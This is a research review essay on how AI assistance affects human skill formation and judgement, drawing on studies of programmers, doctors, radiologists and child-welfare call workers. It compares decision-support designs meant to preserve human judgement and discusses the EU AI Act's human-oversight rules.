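Programmers often have to learn new tools on the job, so programming is a good place to study whether people learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

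The programmers who had the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's own summary. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations, far larger than in the second fractions experiment. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap between people with and without the assistant was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, people learn much of the work by fixing the errors that make it slow and annoying, which is also the part they most want to hand over.

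Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
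| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code were busy throughout and took the longest, but they learned the least. Time spent with a tool may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone is thinking. However, the groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. The 86% comes from two programmers, who may simply have been curious.

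The experiment also couldn't show whether the people without AI would remember more a month later, because the quiz came straight after the tasks. The assistant was a chatbot that people had to question, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that do the work by themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for coding agents, which improved productivity but harmed understanding.

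### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Reports of "deskilling" often confuse losing a skill with never acquiring it. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, uses "deskilling" only for the decline of skills people already have, and "upskilling inhibition" for cases where a tool stops people, especially trainees, from acquiring a skill. In one example from the review, AI handles all the simple cases in a pathology department. Older pathologists would slowly lose their familiarity with ordinary samples, and the next generation would never gain it.

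The evidence that AI use stops people from learning skills is stronger than the evidence that it erodes skills they already have. *Is AI making us stupid?*, by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, argues that handing practice over to AI will almost certainly interfere with learning, because people learn skills by practising. The paper is more cautious about the loss of existing skills, for which its main recent example is the Polish colonoscopy study. Shen and Tamkin's experiment concerns learning. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't fit neatly into either category, since most of the participants had learned fractions and reading long before and had no time to forget them.

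A third possibility is that using AI leaves people's unaided abilities unchanged, as with Krakauer's calculator users. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not once they no longer had access to it.

What an employer should do depends on whether a skill has faded or was never learned. A doctor whose skill has faded might recover it with a few weeks of unaided practice, because she knows what good work looks like and can tell when hers falls short. Refresher courses won't help a trainee who never had the skill. She needs the training she missed, from somebody who still has the skill.

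AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high school students practised mathematics. Students with an AI that solved problems for them did better while practising, but worse in a later test without it, than students who had never had AI. A second version of the AI probed what students knew and helped them fill the gaps instead of giving answers. Students who used it did no worse in the test than those who had never had AI.

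An AI tutor can help learners, not merely avoid harming them. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students at Harvard learned more from an AI tutor built for teaching than from an active-learning class on the same material, though the trial doesn't show how they would have done working alone. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with an AI detection tool later performed better colonoscopies by themselves than doctors who trained conventionally. That study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. Still, a tool that points out many adenomas could plausibly teach a beginner what they look like, though it might also make an expert stop looking for them.

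So the same kind of tool could in principle help trainees and harm experienced doctors, the opposite of what the earlier arguments about loan officers and nurses suggested. The difference may lie in feedback. When a tool draws a box around an adenoma, the trainee can see what it marked and check it for herself, whereas a recruit at a bank who receives a recommendation to decline a loan has nothing to look at.

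### Handing over decisions about values

Unlike finding a polyp or fixing code, decisions about values seldom have right answers that somebody can check, and there is much less evidence about how using AI affects people's ability to make them. Four of the 22 articles in Natali and colleagues' systematic review raise the concern that AI could erode doctors' moral skills. But six of the 22 are interview studies and the other 16 are reviews, essays or opinion pieces, so they mostly record what people fear. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

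Cash and colleagues describe an experiment that comes fairly close to everyday practical judgement. People learned about a topic through either a Google search or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without any help. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less distinctive advice, which readers rated as less helpful. However, the experiment shows that they knew less about the topic, and being well informed doesn't guarantee that someone will advise friends well.

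Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what people actually ask for. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They were looking for three kinds of risk to the user:

- **Distorted beliefs**, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion.
- **Distorted value judgements**, as when a user relies on the chatbot to tell her whether she is a good person.
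- **Distorted actions**, as when a user asks what to say to a partner and sends the answer word for word.

Severe cases of behaviour close to deference were rare, making up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations each for value judgements and for actions. In these cases, users systematically outsourced moral judgement to AI or handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

Rates were higher where practical judgement matters most. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% includes the risk of distorted beliefs, so it doesn't measure how many people let Claude make their decisions.

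It is hard to say whether these figures are worrying. Most conversations showed no sign that people were handing over their moral judgement, which supports Yang's view that users will often stay involved. But at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases of each kind daily. The study also counted conversations rather than people. Someone who asks for a script before every difficult talk with her husband may have only one such conversation a month among dozens on other subjects, so the share of people affected may be higher than the share of conversations.

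Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found such signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, and found no signs of distorted value judgements. Distorted value judgements could have gone unreported, though, because a person who had absorbed someone else's values would have no particular reason to come back and complain.

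Users also gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. But if users like being told what to do, a company that trains its chatbot on their ratings could encourage deference without meaning to.

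None of this evidence measures unaided judgement. Sharma and colleagues examined one conversation at a time and defined their risks by what happens to a person in a situation, not by what she is able to do. A woman who lets Claude write one apology could still write the next one herself. A single conversation cannot show whether she could still do so after Claude had written a hundred, which is what matters for habituation.

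### Why a correlation can't settle it

Researchers could instead ask whether people who use more AI have less practical wisdom (phronesis). McLoughlin and colleagues (2026) measured both AI use and practical wisdom, so their study addresses the subject more directly than studies of polyp detection do. But a correlation between the two wouldn't show which one affects the other.

If heavy AI users scored lower on tests of unaided judgement, AI might have weakened their judgement, or people who find decisions difficult might turn to AI more often. Something else might also cause both poor judgement and heavy use. For example, a man going through a divorce may judge badly and talk to a chatbot because he is lonely and short of sleep.

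A positive correlation would be just as ambiguous, since wise people may be quicker to see what a tool is good for. A correlation of zero could mean that harm to beginners and benefits to experts cancel out. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Within the AI group, people who hadn't used the tool scored 24 percentage points higher than those who had asked it for answers. But the AI group as a whole scored only six points below the control group, and participants had been assigned to those two groups at random.

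Testing the same people's unaided judgement twice would help show whether AI use weakens it. If heavy and light users began with equal scores and the heavy users then fell behind, poor judgement at the start couldn't explain the gap. But an event between the two tests, such as a divorce, could still explain it.

### How far polyps and code stand in for practical judgement

Detecting adenomas resembles practical judgement in some ways. The doctor has to notice a particular thing that nobody has pointed out, and she learns to do so through long experience, which is how Aristotle describes the perception of particulars. If three months of using an AI tool can weaken that perception in doctors with decades of practice, other trained perception might be fragile too.

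An endoscopist looking for adenomas has a fixed goal. She doesn't have to ask whether finding them is worthwhile or whose interests count. If phronesis includes working out what a good outcome would be in a particular case, as some readers of Aristotle think, studies of adenoma detection don't test that part of it. A fairer test would be the conversation after the colonoscopy, when she and a frail 88-year-old man decide whether removing a growth is worth the risk.

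Understanding code is less like practical judgement, since a programmer can know everything about Trio and have no idea what to say to a grieving friend. But the AI group learned less because they met fewer errors and had to fix fewer of them alone, and the same may apply to judgement. People learn to apologise, for example, partly by doing it badly and seeing the other person's face. Someone who gives up sooner on a hard fraction problem might also stop thinking sooner about a hard decision, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

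Practical judgement may be more resilient than these skills. A doctor looks for adenomas only at work, so an AI tool can affect all the practice she gets at it, whereas she judges people and priorities throughout the day. Cash and colleagues point out that people who train on a mental task tend to improve only at that task, and that basic abilities such as attention are hard to change. This suggests that the damage from AI would also be narrow, contrary to Eisikovits and Feldman's fear that people who judge less at work will become worse judges at home, although research on memory exercises is fairly indirect evidence about practical judgement.

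Practical judgement could also be more fragile than diagnostic skill, because people get poor feedback on it. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, but no test can confirm whether a manager was right to give someone a second chance. If her judgement got worse, she and her employer might not notice.

### A study that would test displacement

A direct test needs a job in which people exercise practical judgement, a tool that takes some of it over, and a comparison group that carries on without the tool. A bank's hardship team would do. Its officers decide what to offer borrowers who have fallen behind, and when to press them for payment. The study could run like this:

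1. Test every officer unaided. Actors play borrowers, and each case includes an important fact that comes out only if the officer asks the right question or notices a hint.
2. Choose half the branches at random to receive software that recommends what to do in each case. Include new recruits and experienced officers in both halves.
3. During the next 18 months, check for displacement by slipping in a few test cases where the recommendation stays the same but an important fact changes.
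4. Test everyone again without the software, using new cases.
5. Let everyone work unaided for two months, then test them a third time.

The examiners should score what each officer noticed, what she decided and how well she explained the decision to the borrower, without knowing which branch she came from. If experienced officers with the software got worse while those without it didn't, their judgement would have decayed. If recruits with the software improved less than other recruits, they would have failed to learn. A quick recovery in the third test would suggest that officers had mostly stopped trying, as Liu and colleagues' participants may have done.

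The claim that displacement weakens judgement would be seriously in doubt if there were clear displacement in the third step and no difference between the branches in the fourth. This result wouldn't rule out harm over ten years, but it would shift the burden of proof to the pessimists.

Such a study would be expensive. It would need about 175 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and more if officers at the same branch tend to judge alike. Scoring would be even harder. If examiners agreed no better than the graders in *EuroExec*, whose scores correlated at only 0.29, the bank would need a panel of about ten examiners for each answer for the average scores of two such panels to correlate at 0.8.

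A trial of the bank's software would also have to keep the comparison group away from AI for 18 months. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after clearer warnings. Those tasks took less than an afternoon. An officer with a chatbot on her phone and a difficult letter to write to a widower would be much more tempted, and if enough of her colleagues also used AI, the bank's software would look harmless only because both groups had been using it.

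## Design choices that preserve or remove judgement

A bank that can't wait for an 18-month trial still has to decide what its officers see on their screens and when. Researchers have tested many of these choices, mostly in short experiments that measure how well people decide with the tool (A). Far fewer studies have measured how well the same people decide without it afterwards (H1), so a design with good results may improve decisions only while people have the tool.

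### Automation bias and approval by default

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a pilot relies on automatic alerts instead of watching the instruments. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by ordering an invasive test the patient doesn't need.

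Specialists are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from about 82% to about 45%.

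People can slip into approving software's recommendations by default without deciding to stop judging them. Suppose an officer handles 200 cases a day and the software gets ten of them wrong. At first she checks every file, but 190 of her checks change nothing, so she starts checking one file in ten. She now finds about one mistake a day, and the other nine go out under her name. If nobody tells her about those nine, the software will seem far more reliable than it is, which gives her a reason to check even less. The interface can speed this up, for instance if approving takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation.

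The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. A design that makes people disagree with the tool more often is therefore an improvement only if they disagree in the right cases.

### The call workers who saw wrong scores

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report about a child needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers could override the tool, but if its score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

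Some of the tool's database queries then wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers had not simply ignored the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among cases with a corrected removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't follow the tool blindly either:

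| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Supervisor's approval needed not to investigate (all such cases) | 66% |
| Supervisor's approval needed only because of the malfunction | 57% |

The extra investigations were often justified. Among investigated families whose scores of 11–15 were too low, more than half went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

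The workers need not have realised that any score was wrong. They knew what the caller had said and could open the family's records, so an alarming history would have worried them whatever the score. This is an example of heeding a system, and good evidence that the tool had not displaced their judgement, because they made different decisions about families with similar scores when the facts behind those scores differed.

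The success was partial, since workers still investigated 57% of the families whom the malfunction had wrongly put in the top group, though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. Below the top scores, workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. Most of the errors were small, and the main standard for a "correct" score was the tool's own calculation rather than the truth about the child.

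De-Arteaga and colleagues point to three conditions that may have protected the workers' judgement: they could still see the original records, they had authority to disagree with the tool, and they had learned the job before it existed. The study didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well, which is the position of the bank recruit who has only read files with a verdict at the top.

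In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in another county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a risk score. They didn't have to look at it or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

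Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to facts it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed there. Grimon and Mills think the tool may have saved the teams from searching through the family's history, so that they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted it.

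This trial is probably the best evidence that a risk score can augment judgement in real work. However, it tested the whole arrangement at once, including the voluntary use and the team discussion, and it didn't measure how well the workers would later have decided without the score. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this result depends on their modelling because the algorithm didn't decide any families' cases alone.

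### Committing to a view before seeing the advice

If a person must record her own view before seeing the system's advice, she has to look at the case without the advice influencing what she notices. She can then compare the advice with her own view.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They also found its advice less useful, although the extra step did not slow them down.

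So committing first made the radiologists more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. One explanation is anchoring, or sticking to a first impression despite later evidence. A doctor who types "viral infection" before seeing the AI's output may then defend her diagnosis instead of testing it. Sokol and colleagues name anchoring and premature closure (reaching a conclusion before considering all the evidence) as the two most common causes of faulty diagnostic reasoning, and add that both seem to be more common among experts.

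It might help to ask doctors for something less final than a verdict. A doctor could list the findings that worry her, estimate the rough probability of sepsis and say what would change her mind. She would still have to examine the child, but she would be less committed to a position. This takes longer than ticking a box, and a hospital would need to test whether tired doctors filled in the form thoughtfully or copied earlier entries.

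### A verdict, reasons for it, or evidence on several options

Many systems give a recommendation and then explain it. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls this "recommend and defend" and objects that the explanation usually describes how the AI reached its conclusion rather than what the user needs to reach her own.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation regardless of whether it is correct, as experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of experiments with generative AI, appears more favourable to explanations. It found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation.

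Both results could be true. If an AI is usually better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will tend to raise their average score, even if they are no better at noticing when it is wrong. To find out whether an explanation supports judgement, researchers have to look separately at cases where the advice is bad.

The Allegheny tool gave no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs to the score might have helped workers spot the malfunction, because they would have seen the false zeros. But they also suggest that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. An explanation that prompts people to check the original records therefore seems safer than one that replaces them.

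The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a different arrangement, which he calls hypothesis-driven decision support. It works roughly like this:

1. The user suggests one or more possible answers.
2. The tool sets out the evidence for and against each.
3. It explains the trade-offs between them, without recommending one.
4. The user decides, or suggests another possibility and starts again.

A doctor who suspects a viral infection could ask the tool for evidence against that diagnosis, and it might show her that the patient's blood pressure is falling. She could then ask for evidence against sepsis. A conventional tool would instead give her a probability of sepsis and a list of the measurements that raised it.

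Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received recommendations. However, they also failed slightly more often to use the AI when it would have helped them (under-reliance).

Miller's approach has a further weakness if the user supplies every hypothesis, because a doctor who never thinks of a rare metabolic disease will not ask about it. The tool could suggest possibilities she has missed, but she would then do less of the noticing herself, and the evidence it selects could steer her much as a Socratic assistant's questions can. The tool also gives her more to read. That may be well worth it for an unhurried decision about long-term treatment, but a doctor resuscitating a child needs a short answer.

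### Pauses and prompts

Some designs leave the advice unchanged but interrupt the user before she accepts it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos called such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. They tested three of them with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The first showed the AI's advice only if the person asked for it, the second made her decide first and then let her revise her answer, and the third made her wait for the advice.

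People followed wrong advice less often with these interruptions than with ordinary explanations, though the interruptions didn't eliminate the problem. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably have dropped the most effective ones. The designs also mainly helped people who like effortful thinking, who perhaps needed help least.

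That experiment measured decisions made with the AI, whereas *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) examined what people could do afterwards. It analysed the results of 704 adults in Britain who practised ten fraction problems and then tried six more without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that explained how to approach each problem but gave the full answer only if asked.

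Some participants also received feedback on their own thinking (metacognitive feedback). After each practice problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. The message didn't include advice to use the assistant less. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used only general guidance or no AI, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer.

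| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Taking the groups together, people who received feedback got about 66% of the test right, while those who had the AI without feedback got about 60%. Similar proportions of both asked the assistant for at least one full answer, but those who received feedback were less likely to do so again on the next problem.

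The points led people to use the assistant less often, but their test scores were no better. The feedback was more effective, and people who received it also reported less mental effort than those with the points.

The evidence that the feedback helps is fairly thin. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect and used one-sided tests, but the usual 95% confidence interval for test performance just includes no effect. The feedback brought people only back to about the level of the group without AI, and the test came straight after practice.

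The AI-only group's result suggests another useful design choice, which is to give a full answer only when the user requests it. This group scored only three percentage points below the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of its members ever asked for a full answer, whereas in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, 61% of one AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Maier and colleagues think having to request the answer may have discouraged people from handing over the work.

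Prompts work only if people put up with them. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) describe a small study in which people who used a chatbot that simply answered questions did better on an immediate test than those who used a Socratic chatbot, because most users of the Socratic one disengaged. They also cite a two-year school trial in which an AI tutor that coached pupils instead of giving answers produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. A fraction experiment that lasts less than an hour can't show whether an officer would still read the feedback after 500 files.

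### Which cases the software takes

Designers also choose whether a person and a system judge every case together or each handle different cases or subtasks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Their 2026 update covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and finds the same pattern.

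| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 review, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The second result would follow if people often overrode the AI when it was right.

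The update covers only generative AI, so it offers little evidence about risk scores like the one in Allegheny County. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the human alone or the AI alone uses 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also stress that the findings don't establish how people's skills change over time.

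Giving people and AI different parts of a task looks more promising. In the update, experiments that did this had better results on both comparisons. This correlation across experiments may not be causal, because tasks that divide neatly may differ from other tasks in many ways.

Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial, which published its first results in 2023, provides a stronger test. Software sorted the mammograms of about 40,000 women by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read the riskiest. In a comparison group of the same size, two radiologists read every mammogram. The software group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so better sorting may not explain the whole improvement.

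The results measure output, but the same arrangement could be bad for trainees, who need easy images as much as new loan officers need ordinary applications. A hospital that automated the easy cases would still have to give trainees a share of them. It should also have people read a random sample of the automated cases, because otherwise nobody will see the ones the software misclassifies as easy.

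### Learning how decisions turned out

A person who overrides a system needs to know whether she was right, but organisations often track outcomes only for the cases they act on. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, an investigator visits the families that the team selects, while many of the others have no further contact. The team can therefore identify unnecessary investigations more easily than children in danger whom it missed. Grimon and Mills calculate that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment in California had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

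Even complete feedback takes a long time to become informative. Suppose an officer has overridden the software 20 times and was right 12 times. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. If she is right in 60 out of 100 overrides, the chance of a coin doing at least as well falls to about 3%. An officer who overrides the software once a week would need about two years to reach 100 overrides. Branches could pool their overrides by type, such as those for seasonal trades, and learn sooner which types tend to be right.

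Feedback on an algorithm's errors can also lead people to rely on it too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, and other work in which people preferred human judgement despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. An organisation should therefore show the officer how she and the software each performed on the same cases, rather than showing her only the software's worst mistakes.

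It is hard to say how much feedback alone protects judgement. Maier and colleagues, for example, showed every group the correct answer after each practice problem, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback. The case for feedback rests mostly on general research on how people acquire skills, along with Aristotle's point that practice can make people worse as well as better.

### Regular practice without the tool

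An organisation can preserve some unaided work by switching the tool off for certain cases or on certain days. Pilots have long faced the problem of maintaining skills that automation gives them little chance to use. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

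With only 16 pilots and no comparison group, the study can't show that automation caused these difficulties. But it suggests that practice sessions should concentrate on noticing and deciding. For example, a doctor working without decision support for a day should practise these skills rather than typing in orders by hand.

The cost falls on the people whose cases serve as practice. If staff decide a share *s* of cases without the tool, overall accuracy drops by about

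*s* × (A − H1).

To use invented figures, 10% of cases and a gap of ten percentage points would mean the organisation makes one extra mistake in every hundred decisions. It can avoid that mistake if staff practise on closed cases. Richardson and colleagues note that only one adequately large randomised trial, in secondary schools, has compared assistants that leave the thinking to people with assistants that take it over, and then tested the same people unaided. So nobody knows how much practice professionals need, or how often.

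### Time, overrides and blame

All these designs assume that the person has time to use them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on decision support. An officer with four minutes per file can't weigh the evidence for three options, however well the screen presents it. A manager who responds to new software by doubling each officer's caseload therefore changes the design as much as a programmer could.

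Blame matters too. Suppose an officer thinks the system is wrong with probability *p*. Let *F* be the trouble she gets into if she follows it and it is wrong, and *W* the trouble if she overrides it and it was right. To avoid trouble, she should override it only when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *F*).

If a reviewer is blamed equally for wrongly overriding the system and for wrongly approving its decision, she will override whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If a failed override brings four times as much blame, she will wait until she is over 80% sure, and so will approve some decisions she believes are probably wrong. From the outside this will look just like automation bias, but training in how algorithms work would not fix it.

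The Allegheny rule had a milder form of this imbalance, because workers needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a very high score but not to act on one. That could be reasonable if missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary visit. Workers still declined to investigate about a third of those cases, so requiring approval for an override doesn't necessarily prevent it.

Accountability can also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people socially accountable reduced automation bias. The effect may depend on which decisions people must answer for. In the formula, holding someone responsible for the accuracy of all her decisions raises *F* as well as *W*, while investigating only her overrides raises *W* alone. A hospital could review a random sample of the recommendations that doctors accepted, and ask for reasons in those cases too. It could also promise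 not to punish an override that was sensible given what the doctor knew.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include certain software for education, asylum cases and assessing people's creditworthiness. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

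- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of the field they are used in, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training. Providers and organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

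Article 14 of the AI Act rules out the most extreme designs, such as a high-risk system whose output its overseer cannot override. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it requires only awareness of automation bias, and makes the provider responsible for enabling that awareness. Much of the bias comes from the workplace, which the provider doesn't control. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult, since a regulator can rarely prove that someone deferred too much without knowing what the right decision was.

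Awareness of automation bias seems a weak protection against the pressures described above, because an officer who knows about it may still have only four minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The Act allows this, because it lets a provider specify measures for the organisation using its system to carry out. A provider could, for example, specify a minimum time per case or require staff to record their own view first.

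The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If both people see the system's answer before judging for themselves, they might still make the same mistake.

### The design choices compared

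The middle column gives the relation that each choice tends to favour, since the same screen can affect two people differently.

| Design choice | Relation it favours | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict first, with little time per case | Attenuating, or displacing once approval becomes routine | Moderate: wrong advice misled even experienced radiologists, and several studies link time pressure to over-reliance |
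| Own view before the advice | Augmenting, if the person is willing to reconsider | Moderate for independence; weak for accuracy and lasting skill |
| Verdict with reasons for it | Augmenting if she checks the reasons against the case, otherwise attenuating | Mixed: better average results, but also more agreement with wrong advice |
| Evidence for and against several options | Augmenting | Limited: promising short experiments |
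| Forced pauses | Augmenting, while people tolerate them | Moderate for resisting wrong advice; unknown over months |
| Feedback on how she uses the tool | Augmenting | Limited: one randomised experiment, on fractions, with a borderline result |
| Software takes the easy cases | Displacing for those cases, and augmenting for the rest if she gets more time for them | Strong for results in breast screening; weak for the effect on trainees |
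| News of how decisions turned out | Augmenting | Weak as a separate measure, though general research on skill supports it |
| Regular practice without the tool | None directly; it helps her stay able to judge | Weak: no adequate trial among professionals |
| Original facts available, with real authority to override | Augmenting | Moderate: one observational study, and one randomised trial of a whole arrangement |
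| More blame for a failed override than for a wrong approval | Displacing | Weak: mostly reasoning about incentives, with some research on accountability |
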